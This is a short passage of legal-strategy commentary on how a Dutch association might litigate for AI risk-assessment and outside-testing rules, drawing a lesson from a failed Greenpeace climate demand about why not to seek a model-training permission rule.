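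In the Netherlands, the association could also ask for binding rules on risk assessment and outside testing, as far as EU law allows, and leave the details to the state. It should probably not ask for a rule requiring developers to get permission before training a model. Greenpeace's failed demand for a numerical climate target now limits what a Dutch court can do if the government's new targets are too weak. A failed demand for a permission rule could limit later AI cases in the same way, and developers would cite the ruling whenever a parliament considered a licensing law.
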